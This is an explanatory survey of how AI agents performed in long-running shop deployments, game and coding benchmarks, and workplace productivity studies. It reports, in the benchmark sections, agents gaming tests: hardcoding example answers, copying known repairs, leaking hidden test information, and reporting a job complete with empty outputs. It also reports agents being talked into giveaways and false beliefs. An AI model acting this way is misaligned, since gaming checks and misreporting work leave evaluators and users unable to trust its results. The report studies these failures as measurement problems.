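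The model's difficulty was probably in reading the screen, remembering which routes it had tried and abandoning a plan that wasn't working. The scaffold was minimal, so the model had little help with any of these. The task involved no deception or web forms, and the model probably didn't lack information about the game, because fans have been publishing guides to it since the 1990s.

This result is now mainly of historical interest, but it is still a baseline for later attempts. A newer model that gets through the level faster has demonstrated better planning only if it had the same minimal scaffold as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A scaffold that mapped every place the model had visited, or warned it whenever it had spent an hour in the same cave, would remove part of the original problem.

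### Several agents and a public goal

AI Village gives agents more freedom than a shop or a game does. AI Digest has run it since April 2025, with a computer for each agent and a shared group chat. The agents have had to raise money for charity, organise in-person events, make word games and attract newsletter subscribers. They have to decide how to pursue these goals, just as the agents in the post-training experiment had to choose their own training data.

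Kapoor and colleagues list three failures that persisted across the 2025 experiments: agents made false claims, misjudged how certain they should be and got stuck in unproductive loops. These failures can reinforce one another in a group, because when one agent posts a made-up claim in the chat, others build on it. Something similar happened when Seymour Cash and Claudius congratulated each other all night.

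The same survey reports that all three failures became notably less common or less severe with the agents of late 2025, but it gives no rates, so readers can't tell which improved most or how much remained. The goals also changed between experiments, and an easier goal would give an agent fewer chances to get stuck. Repeating an early goal, such as the charity appeal, with newer agents would be a better comparison, although the public's interest in donating to an AI's appeal may have changed too.

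The UK's AI Security Institute used both AI Village and the office shop as evidence that agents struggle in realistic settings. Its *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* says that people at work have to communicate with others, deal with unexpected obstacles and set priorities, and it cites the vending machine's failure to turn a profit. That example is out of date since the second phase of Project Vend, but the trial with the reporters supports the institute's broader point.

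### Three tasks from one researcher's job

Long deployments usually give an agent a job that the testers have never done themselves. In February 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI instead gave Claude Code and ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser with a built-in agent, three tasks from his own work, so he knew what a good result looked like. Kapoor and colleagues name formatting and invented facts as the persistent bottlenecks, and the three tasks expose an agent to these problems in different ways.

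One task was to reproduce an interactive web page for an economic model with 40 adjustable parameters. The original page was available, so an agent could check its copy by changing a parameter in both and comparing the results. Agents had the same advantage, on a much larger scale, when they copied Next.js.

Another task was to write an article about AI progress in 2025 in Epoch AI's style. An agent can look up dates and scores, but no program can check whether the article chose the right developments or sounds like Epoch AI. Invented facts are the most damaging errors because they can look exactly like true ones, so an editor has to check every fact.

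Ho also asked the agents to move a finished article from Google Docs to Substack, a newsletter service, and to Epoch AI's website. The task required no new ideas, but the agent had to operate three sites with different editing tools and carry over the article's formatting. Formatting was one of the two things that gave the agents the most trouble.

These failures limit how much time an agent saves. If Ho needs an hour to publish an article himself and 50 minutes to find and repair an agent's mistakes, the agent saves him ten minutes. The experiment covers one person's job and models available in February 2026, but Ho or a colleague could give the same tasks to each new model.

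### The failures that outlasted the upgrades

| Deployment | Model | Money | Errors without deception or persuasion | Errors that people induced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office shop, spring 2025 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Net loss | False payment account, cubes priced without research | Discounts and free goods |
| Seven machines, to August 2025 | Six, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 | Over $14,000 in sales, no meaningful profit | Happy hour with everything at $1 | $50,000 of credit for nothing |
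| Second phase, to December 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4, then 4.5 | Few loss-making weeks | Illegal wage offer | False election result |
| Wall Street Journal | Setups from both phases | Bankruptcy | | Entire stock given away |
| Andon Market, April to September 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, possibly Opus 4.8 later | $100,000 reduced to $60,000 | Excess stock, neglected attendance policy | |

In the second phase, an agent ran a small shop at a profit, though this shop was inside a friendly office. Anthropic doesn't say whether the shop's profits take into account the cost of running the models, which was a large expense at Andon Market.

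Claudius remained susceptible to persuasion across several models and with much better tools. Anthropic deliberately left out specialised defences, so the project doesn't show that they would fail. A fixed rule in the checkout software that rejects any sale below cost would have prevented the $1 Cybertruck whatever the customer said, but it would not have stopped Claudius from believing a false report of a vote. Andon Market provides less evidence about persuasion because the published accounts focus on staffing and stock.

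The failure to act on stored information has been reported over the longest period. Claudius resumed discounts days after announcing an end to them, and more than a year later Luna neglected an attendance policy it had written. Both agents had a place to store such decisions. Prompts at the right moment helped, whether from a required check before each quotation or from a person asking about the rules. Part of the improvement between phases is therefore due to the people who designed those checks.

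Stronger models were available than the ones running these shops. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 before Sonnet 4.6, and far more capable models had appeared by September. Andon Labs could test whether a better model looks up its own rules without a reminder by moving Luna to one of those later models and keeping Luna's notes, tools and staff the same.

Trouble with websites and forms explains little of what went wrong in the shops. People placed Claudius's orders, so it never had to get through a payment page. Luna had its own card, phone line and internet access, and used them to hire contractors and fit out a shop. In AI Village and in Ho's tasks, the agents had to operate ordinary websites themselves, so a poor result could come from an awkward page as well as from poor judgement. Kapoor and colleagues ask testers to record human help. Such a record would also be useful at Andon Market,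 because a shop assistant who quietly ignores a bad instruction makes Luna look like a better manager.

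## Benchmarks of unfamiliar tasks and what their scores miss

A benchmark gives every model the same tasks, whereas Andon Labs can't give every new model the same shop, staff and customers. But a published task soon stops being unfamiliar, because developers can train on it or on close imitations. Designers who want to test how agents handle novelty therefore have to invent new tasks and keep most of them secret.

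### Games without instructions

François Chollet and Mike Knoop's ARC Prize Foundation has had to replace two benchmarks. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, a model sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Every puzzle was different and the official test puzzles were private, but the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives evidence that models had trained on similar material. During a test, Gemini 3 correctly translated the digits in a puzzle into the benchmark's colours, although the prompt had not explained the code. A developer can make a model familiar with this type of puzzle without seeing the private ones, by having the model invent and solve similar puzzles, checking the solutions with a program, and training the model on the reasoning that worked.

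ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is a set of games played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player presses a key or clicks on a cell, without being told what the objects are, what the keys do or how to win. The games contain no letters, numbers or cultural conventions such as green for "go", so they require only basic ideas about objects, space, simple physics and purposeful movement.

The foundation set up its own game studio and gave it a practical test of novelty. If one program could solve two games and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too similar. Random moves were supposed to win at most once in 10,000 attempts, except on some easy opening levels. Ten members of the public tried each game, and at least two had to finish it without practice. Only 25 of the games are public. The other 110 are harder and have mostly different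 rules, which limits what a developer can gain by training on the public ones.

### How the score counts moves

ARC-AGI-3 measures how many moves a player needs, including the moves spent working out the rules. Thinking doesn't count as a move. If a typical successful person finishes a level in h moves and the agent needs a moves, the agent's score for that level is

S = (h/a)²

with a small bonus for beating the human figure. An agent that takes twice as many moves as a person gets 25%, not 50%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the score and the fifth contributes 5/15. An agent that finishes the first three levels with twice the human number of moves, then gets stuck, scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15 × 25%, or 10%.

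When the benchmark was released, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.50%, on the 55 private games used to test commercial models. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%. If every game had five levels, an agent could score 0.5% by finishing the first level of four games as efficiently as a person and completing no levels in the other 51. To save money, the foundation stops an agent once it has used five times the human number of moves on a level, so a score near zero could come from an agent that was about to work out the rules or from one that was moving aimlessly.

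These scores may partly reflect models' difficulty in reading the grid. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes five games that imitate public ARC-AGI-3 games using short strings of characters. People's efficiency advantage did not reappear in these text versions, though the imitation was only approximate because some of the original puzzles are inherently spatial. The foundation argues that perception isn't what limits the models' scores, since Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one game with a specially designed scaffold. But the same scaffold left it at 0% on another game, so the result shows only that the model could read some of the grids well enough.

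### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a best score of 62.7% with one scaffold and 99.9% with another, on the same private set of games. Much of the difference between the two scores came from memory. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) notes that the benchmark leaves several choices to the scaffold's designer, including how the agent manages context and memory.

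With the Standard scaffold, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. With the Provider Adapter, the system also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacted long conversations using OpenAI's method. The effort setting controls how much the model reasons before it replies.

| Effort setting | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
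|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

With the Provider Adapter, Astra did almost as well at the lowest effort setting as at the highest. With the Standard scaffold, lower effort generally meant a lower score and often a higher cost. One likely explanation is that Astra kept having to rebuild an understanding of the game that its notes hadn't fully preserved. Consistent with this, Astra used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter on games it solved with both scaffolds.

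ARC Prize uses the Standard scaffold to compare models from different companies, so 62.7% is more comparable to March's 0.50%. The higher score better represents what a customer could get with OpenAI's own software, and is arguably fairer to compare with people's scores, since people don't forget their reasoning between moves. At the highest effort setting with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the median successful player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after models could finish the games.

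While playing, Astra took detailed notes in a shorthand it had invented. One note gave the turn number, the player's coordinates, what the player was carrying and the direction the player faced. With a third scaffold that let it run code, Astra wrote separate programs to find its way through a maze, fight guards and predict patrols, using rules nobody had given it.

OpenAI said that Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but said it was not claiming that Astra is artificial general intelligence, which it defines as a system that can learn any skill a person can, just as efficiently. The games are small, and each has fixed rules and a fixed goal. A player has to discover the goal but never has to decide whether it is worth pursuing. Outsiders also can't check whether OpenAI trained Astra on similar games, though simple memorisation is unlikely because the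 private games have different rules.

### Practising an obscure board game

Most ARC-AGI-3 games take people only a few minutes. Epoch AI wanted to see whether agents could get better at a longer task by practising it, so it chose Earthborne Rangers, a card-based game in which the player explores a wilderness and pursues objectives. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) explains that the game is obscure and needs little spatial reasoning, and that the opening segment alone takes a person two to four hours.

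Agents received the rulebook, a card database and a map, and played the opening segment 10 or 30 times. Only the last fifth of the attempts counted towards the score, so agents could use the earlier ones to experiment and take notes. An experienced human player achieved 20 of the 21 objectives. In the results published on 1 July, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored far below that, and their scores stayed roughly flat over 30 attempts.

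Fatigue accounted for many of the lost objectives. In this game, fatigue removes cards from the player's deck, and a day ends when the deck runs out. The expert lost about 0.6 cards a round to fatigue and got about 15 rounds a day. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards a round and got fewer than eight rounds a day, while random play got about five. The agents often pursued objectives without first dealing with the creatures and obstacles that caused fatigue.

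The agents also experimented too little. Players build a 24-card deck before each attempt, and the best deck may allow twice the score of the worst. There are 32 basic types of deck, yet each agent used one type in at least half of its practice attempts. A strategy guide from an experienced player added only 2 to 3.5 objectives to the agents' scores. Epoch AI concluded that AI systems remained fairly limited by their training distributions, but warned that a better setup might change the result.

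The setup and models changed over the following months. A more specific strategy guide had a larger effect, which weakens the claim that agents could hardly use good advice. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, the benchmark's web page, also reports that the best time to compact an agent's context differed between models. With earlier compaction, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher (almost three objectives) and Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower.

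To measure learning, Epoch AI compared agents given ten attempts with agents given two. In July, the extra attempts made no measurable difference or lowered the score. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives with ten attempts than with two in one version of the test, and other leading models gained two or three. The July finding was correct for the models and setup tested then, but it no longer holds for the best models.

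GPT-6 Astra also improved its score by finding a card that let it avoid much of the game's fatigue and travel. The best player among the 15 people Epoch AI recruited for its study had used the same card. Epoch AI then banned the card because it wanted to measure broad learning rather than "one weird trick". The ban is reasonable for a test of tactics, but finding a legal shortcut is also a way of learning an unfamiliar game. The ban also makes the comparison with humans less fair to the models, because the people played before it and could use the card. Since Astra's release, Epoch AI has found that leading models scored higher on average than the median person and occasionally matched the best.

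Generality Labs, which audited the benchmark for Epoch AI, considered the game very well constructed but thought the setup kept agents from showing all they could learn. It suggested warning agents before compaction and making them reorganise their notes. Epoch AI declined because it wanted to test whether agents would manage their notes without help. The scores may therefore understate what agents could learn with better support.

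### Two examples and six hidden tests

An agent can also face an unfamiliar task when a customer's examples cover only part of what the customer wants. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested this by asking coding agents to build other agents. Ten of the 25 tasks required building an agent from scratch, such as one that translates scientific PDFs. Another ten required adding features to an existing agent, and five required improving an agent's score on a benchmark.

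For the first two kinds of task, the coding agent had a written list of requirements and two example cases to test its work on. The researchers then froze the agent it had built and ran it on six hidden cases, which covered requirements the examples left out. Another language model graded the results. Within each group of tasks, all the new agents ran on the same underlying model, so differences between their scores came mainly from how the coding agents had built them.

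Eleven attempts at building from nothing ended with a score of at least 90 out of 100 on the examples but averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases. In one of them, the agent had written the answers to both examples into its code. On one of the improvement tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote separate instructions for each type of task it had seen and chose between them by keyword. This raised the score by 59.4 points on the visible tasks and lowered it by 15.1 on the hidden ones.

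The best coding agent, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, averaged 19.1 on the hidden cases when building from scratch, compared with 13.7 for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol also graded these tasks, so favouritism towards its own work can't explain DeepSeek-V4-Pro's lead. The two best averaged 31.6 when adding features. Many of the new agents did not run at all. The program failed in 58% of the hidden trials that the researchers traced, usually by crashing or running out of time, although its code looked about as good as the code that worked. Other failures were silent. One agent left four of its five required types of output empty on every hidden case and still reported the job complete.

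Two examples are very few, but increasing the number to four did not improve the average on either task the researchers checked. When they raised the time limit for each case from 600 to 1,500 seconds and set a stricter requirement for how the new agents should run, the averages were still far apart, at 70.3 on the last visible test and 31.5 on the hidden cases. The coding agents had the full written requirements and could have made up their own test cases. When Wang and colleagues told them to do so, the average on one task rose from 39.2 to 48.9, but a difference that small could be chance.

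The tests didn't include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, so these scores don't show what the best agents of late 2026 could do. Scores also vary a great deal between attempts, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5 on one of the feature tasks under identical conditions. The contrast between visible and hidden scores is stronger evidence than the ranking of models because it recurred across models and kinds of task.

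### Finished projects as exam questions

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) has 1,490 tasks in 55 fields, taken from projects that more than 250 professionals had already completed. The researchers published only about a tenth of the tasks. An agent might have to lay out a circuit board, price a financial option or build a 3D model, using the same software as a professional. A program then compares the result with the professional's or checks it against specific criteria.

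This need for a checkable result limits which work can become a task. The researchers would reject a request to design a role-playing game with monsters, because success has no objective definition. They would accept a request to reproduce a particular game, because a program can compare the copy with the original. Reproducing a game is still realistic and difficult work, but the agent no longer has to decide what would make a good game.

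In the first results, from June 2026, GPT-5.5 in Codex did best. It fully completed 24.0% of the public tasks, although it had scored 82% on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. It completed 38.1% of the easiest group and none of the hardest. No agent completed more than 2.6% of the hardest group, or one task in 38.

Version 1.1 has 122 public tasks. A November copy of Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* gives these scores for the leading models:

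| Model | Tasks fully completed | Average score with partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 45.9% | 77.4% |
| Kimi 3.1 Pro | 43.4% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 71.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6% | 73.1% |

Gemini 4 Carbon leads GPT-6 Astra by only four tasks. No model appears in both sets of results, so part of the rise since June may come from the change of tasks. The partial scores show that many failures were not total. If every completed task counts as 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon averaged about 58% on the tasks it failed. Depending on what was missing, a client might repair that work quickly or have to start again.

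Sun and colleagues examined the failures of Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code. About three-quarters came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach, which the researchers attribute to a lack of specialist knowledge. The agents often wrote their own scripts instead of using the professional software. A lack of specialist knowledge could explain this, but an agent could also know which program an engineer would use and avoid it because the agent is bad at operating menus and windows. In 34% of the public tasks, the main tool is a program with this kind of interface.

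### Faulty repairs and copied answers

Even a large set of real tasks can produce misleading scores if its tests are faulty or models have seen the answers. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026) and recommended SWE-bench Pro, another collection of repairs from real software projects. According to a summary of the audit on the website Useful Machines, OpenAI examined 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of those 138, all of which its o3 model had failed to solve consistently.

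That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If the tests for all 82 rejected correct solutions, an agent that didn't rely on remembered repairs could score at most about 84%. The best published score had reached 80.9%, so there might have been little room left to measure improvement. However, a model that remembered the original repair could pass even a test that wrongly rejected other solutions. Faulty tests can therefore lower a benchmark's scores while contamination raises them.

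Less than five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were also broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* says that some tasks were too strict and others vague or misleading, and that OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the test. Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the test after finding that some models copied the answer from the project's record of past changes.

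Hyrax (2026), a software company's blog, reports that Cursor found Claude Opus 4.8 had looked up the repair in 63% of its successful attempts, either in the project's history or on the web. When Cursor blocked access to both, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

These figures suggest that Opus 4.8 could have solved many of the problems whose answers it copied. It looked up the answer on about 55% of all tasks, but its score fell only 14 points when it could no longer do so. If nothing else changed between the tests, it solved about three-quarters of those tasks without looking up the answer. Copying an answer therefore doesn't show whether an agent could have solved the task itself. The 73.0% score could still include repairs that the model remembered from training, which blocking the web doesn't prevent.

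### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR encountered the same problem in June 2026 when it measured the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its simple scaffold. In one task, it hid code in its trial submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

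METR (2026) calculated the model's 50% horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The estimates differ so much because METR has few of the longest tasks, which largely determine where the curve crosses 50%. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of these tasks. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

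METR usually counts cheating as failure, which usefully measures how often the agent delivers honest work. But this can underestimate ability, as Cursor's experiment suggests. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put GPT-5.6 Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6, a model five months older. Counting cheating as success is worse, because finding a hidden answer may take no more skill on a forty-hour task than on a short one.

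METR considers none of the three figures robust. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions. Repairing the exploited tasks and running them again would give better evidence than choosing among the three figures. METR also notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

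### Limits that hide ability

Budgets can make scores too low, but they don't explain most failures on these tests. Agents' Last Exam stops each attempt after five hours, and only 3.8% of attempts reached that limit. In AgentSWE's main trials of agents built from scratch, 15 of 270 reached the time limit. But time is only one kind of budget. An agent that stopped early might have done better if a scaffold had made it check its work and continue.

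Memory had a much larger effect, as both Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores and the compaction results in Earthborne Rangers show. Poor memory is an incidental obstacle for a researcher who wants to know whether a model can work out unfamiliar rules, and the test should remove that obstacle. But someone planning to leave an agent unattended for a month needs to know how well it copes when its context fills up.

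The scaffold may also have lowered some models' scores, as it did on CORE-Bench. On AgentSWE's PDF translation task, GPT-5.5 scored 21.8 with Codex and 42.8 with OpenCode, an open-source alternative. But each figure comes from one attempt, and other models' scores on other tasks sometimes varied more than this between attempts in the same scaffold.

### Comparing the scores with engineers' experience

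Benchmark results support practitioners' complaints that agents settle too early. Agents playing Earthborne Rangers kept using the same type of deck, much as the personality agent in the shadow evaluation chose one of its three methods after five hours. Agents that failed AgentSWE's hidden cases had often stopped once the visible ones worked. Lee and colleagues found the same fault in scientific research, where agents trusted checks that covered only part of what the scientists had requested.

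Agents delivered large, working programs in the compiler and Bun projects, but Carlini and Sumner had thousands of tests and kept changing their instructions when something went wrong. AgentSWE's coding agents, which scored low, had two examples and nobody to correct them. An engineer who has only a short description and a couple of examples should expect results closer to AgentSWE's.

Findings conflict more directly on whether agents damage code that already works. In *SWEeper-Bench* (2026), 15 agents had to find and repair bugs in interactive software. The best, Grok 4.6, succeeded on 59.0% of tasks. Most failures occurred because the agent didn't fix the target bug, and existing features still worked in at least 97.5% of cases for every agent. Carlini, by contrast, found that new features and fixes frequently broke his compiler. The amount of change probably explains the difference, since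 each SWEeper-Bench task involved a limited repair, while Carlini's agents worked on the same program for two weeks. Snorkel AI also found that problems accumulated in its test of repeated changes to one program. Automated tests may also miss problems such as working code that a project's maintainers would reject.

Astra's near-perfect ARC-AGI-3 score and the poor judgement of agents running shops are the hardest results to reconcile. The shops in the published accounts used older models, so part of the difference may be due to improvements in the models. But games also give faster and clearer feedback than shops, whichever model is used. A game responds to every move, and finishing a level confirms that the player has understood the rules. If Luna, one of the shop agents, ordered too many candles, it could wait weeks for evidence of the mistake, and even then slow sales might have another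 cause.

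## Measured results inside companies and laboratories

In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial comparing programmers' work with and without AI, a comparison that benchmark scores and a shop's losses don't provide. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports how 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks in mature open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Chance decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

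### Slower, but convinced they were faster

The programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20%, but their tasks took 19% longer with AI than without it. The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so the trial is better evidence that AI slowed these programmers down than of how much.

METR (2025) worried that readers would conclude from the result that AI tools were not generally capable or useful. The programmers already knew their projects' unwritten rules, which the models had not learned. Someone new to the code might have gained more from the same tools.

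METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten programmers who had also taken part in the first trial, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new participants, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may not have saved either group any time.

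METR thinks these estimates are probably too low because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. Some programmers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably put off others. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting jobs that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20.

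Suppose a programmer has eight two-hour jobs on which AI makes no difference, and one job that takes 20 hours without AI and two with it. The whole list takes 36 hours without AI and 18 with it. If the programmer leaves the long job out of the trial, the trial records 16 hours either way and shows no benefit.

Participants who ran several agents at once also had trouble saying how long a task took, because they worked on something else while they waited. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimates a 20% speed-up, but its author deliberately chose values that favour a large effect. METR believes AI helped programmers more in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more.

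The first trial is the best available guide to how far to trust people's own estimates. Its participants misjudged their time with AI by a factor of about 1.5 (119 divided by 80). An error that large can make a slowdown look like a speedup, so an engineer's impression can't settle whether an agent saves 20% of their time. The error is too small to make people perceive a fourfold gain by itself, although they may misjudge their time by more when they supervise several agents. The same caution applies to the impressions of engineers who find agents useless.

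### Would maintainers accept the repair?

A fast repair is useful only if the project's maintainers accept it. METR (2026) had four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects review 296 changes written by five AI models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human repairs and accepted only 68% of them, although the projects had merged every one. METR treats 68% as the rate a perfect agent could expect and divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. For example, if maintainers accept a model's repairs for 34% of issues, its adjusted score is 50%.

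Even after this adjustment, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower when maintainers graded their repairs than when the benchmark's tests were used. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the repairs that passed the tests. The adjustment is uncertain because it is based on only 47 repairs, and METR's margins of error don't include that uncertainty.

Maintainers rejected changes mainly because they didn't properly fix the problem, broke other code, or were of poor quality. The Decoder emphasises that many rejections were for functional errors, not style. Code quality was a bigger problem for GPT-5 than for the Claude models, and better code quality accounted for most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

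The quality category includes changes that ignore a project's standards, as when the agents kept adding DDP to nanochat. It also includes code that is merely long-winded, so the study can't show how many rejections were due to unfamiliar conventions.

METR does not claim to have found a limit on what agents can do. Each agent had one attempt and couldn't respond to the maintainers' comments, as a human contributor normally would. METR expects that better prompts would resolve many of the quality problems. The human repairs in the sample changed only about 17 lines on average, and the newest model dates from September 2025, so the study provides little evidence about large changes or the agents of late 2026.

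### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, and merging it makes the change part of the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

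Developers active in early 2025 submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests a month. By April 2026 their average was 44.3. The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61, so the increase didn't come simply from splitting work into smaller pieces.

Other things changed at the company during those months, so the researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of colleagues in the same month. Their preferred model is

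log y = a + m + b × A + c × log(1 + L)

where y is a developer's pull requests in a month, a is a constant for that developer and m a constant for that month. A is 1 in months when the developer uses AI and 0 otherwise, and L is the number of lines AI had written for the developer by the end of the previous month. The estimates are b = 0.11, an immediate gain of about 12%, and c = 0.025, a further gain that grows with use. At the level of use in April 2026 the two AI terms add up to 0.38, which multiplies output by e^0.38, or 1.46.

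The monthly constants account for the difference between 1.46 and 2.09. They capture anything that affected the whole company, which could include better models, so 1.46 may be too low. It may also be too high, because busy developers accumulate more AI-written lines whether or not the lines make them faster. Two other statistical methods put the average effect of adoption at only 14% to 18%, and neither result is significant at the usual 5% level. He and colleagues are confident that AI raised output, but not of the exact amount. They regard their results as an upper bound for the industry because the company set no limit on spending on AI tools.

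The gain was much larger in newer code. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories (separate collections of code) created since 2022. In older ones the estimate was 12%, which could be due to chance. Older code has had more time to accumulate undocumented local conventions, which may explain the difference, and the slowdown Becker and colleagues found also occurred in mature projects. But the company's newer repositories also use more modern technology, and the researchers can't separate its effect from that of age.

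### What merge and revert rates miss

He and colleagues found little change in two common signs of quality. Developers still merged most pull requests, although the rate gradually fell from 91% to 85%. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the next two weeks. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but say they can't rule out slower damage.

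A merge rate depends on the reviewers as well as the code, and reviewing had changed. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share that received automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

A revert happens only after somebody notices a fault and decides to undo the change instead of patching it, so an error like MenuGen's, which would deprive a few customers of their credits, might never lead to one. The revert rate can also mislead when output grows. Reverts per developer increased 1.4-fold while all pull requests increased 1.8-fold, so reverts became a smaller share of pull requests even though there were more of them.

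Time to merge is also a poor measure of quality. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that projects merged agents' pull requests faster than people's, but suggests that the agents' changes may have been narrower. When He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, those written with AI took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging.

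People are reviewing code less closely elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that develop AI. By June 2026, reviewers were writing 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes, and 46% as many on other changes, as they had on changes in early 2024. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person with AI closed without an explicit review. When changes get so little review, a high acceptance rate is weak evidence that agents have learned what maintainers want.

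### How the laboratories score their own research

OpenAI and Anthropic have far more data on agents doing AI research than any outsider. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that works under people's direction and can finish clearly specified pieces of research, even ones that would keep an experienced researcher busy for a few days.

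Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports how often the company's coding agent succeeds when staff use it. In September Anthropic added an R&D Automation Index, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes. The index runs from AL0, where AI is not involved, to AL5, where it works without people. At AL4 Claude "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

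| Measure | Material | Who or what scored it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's task success, to July 2026 | Researchers' sessions with coding agents, grouped by estimated human time | An AI classifier run by OpenAI | People intervened in over half of successful 4–8 hour tasks |
| Anthropic's session success, May 2026 | Staff sessions with Claude Code, grouped by difficulty | A Claude model | 76% success on the most open-ended tasks, up 50 points in six months |
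| Anthropic's index, August 2026 | Slack messages and other work records | Anthropic, using its own models | Claude leads 26% of AI research and development, and no measured area is fully autonomous |

The two companies define success differently. Anthropic counts a session as successful only if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections, while OpenAI can count a task as successful even if a person stepped in. OpenAI's intervention figure covers tasks of four to eight hours, which are shorter than the longest tasks in its definition of an intern.

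OpenAI leaves out sessions whose outcome its classifier could not determine. This is reasonable for a success rate, but it probably removes many tasks where success is hard to define, so the published trend mostly describes work with a recognisable result.

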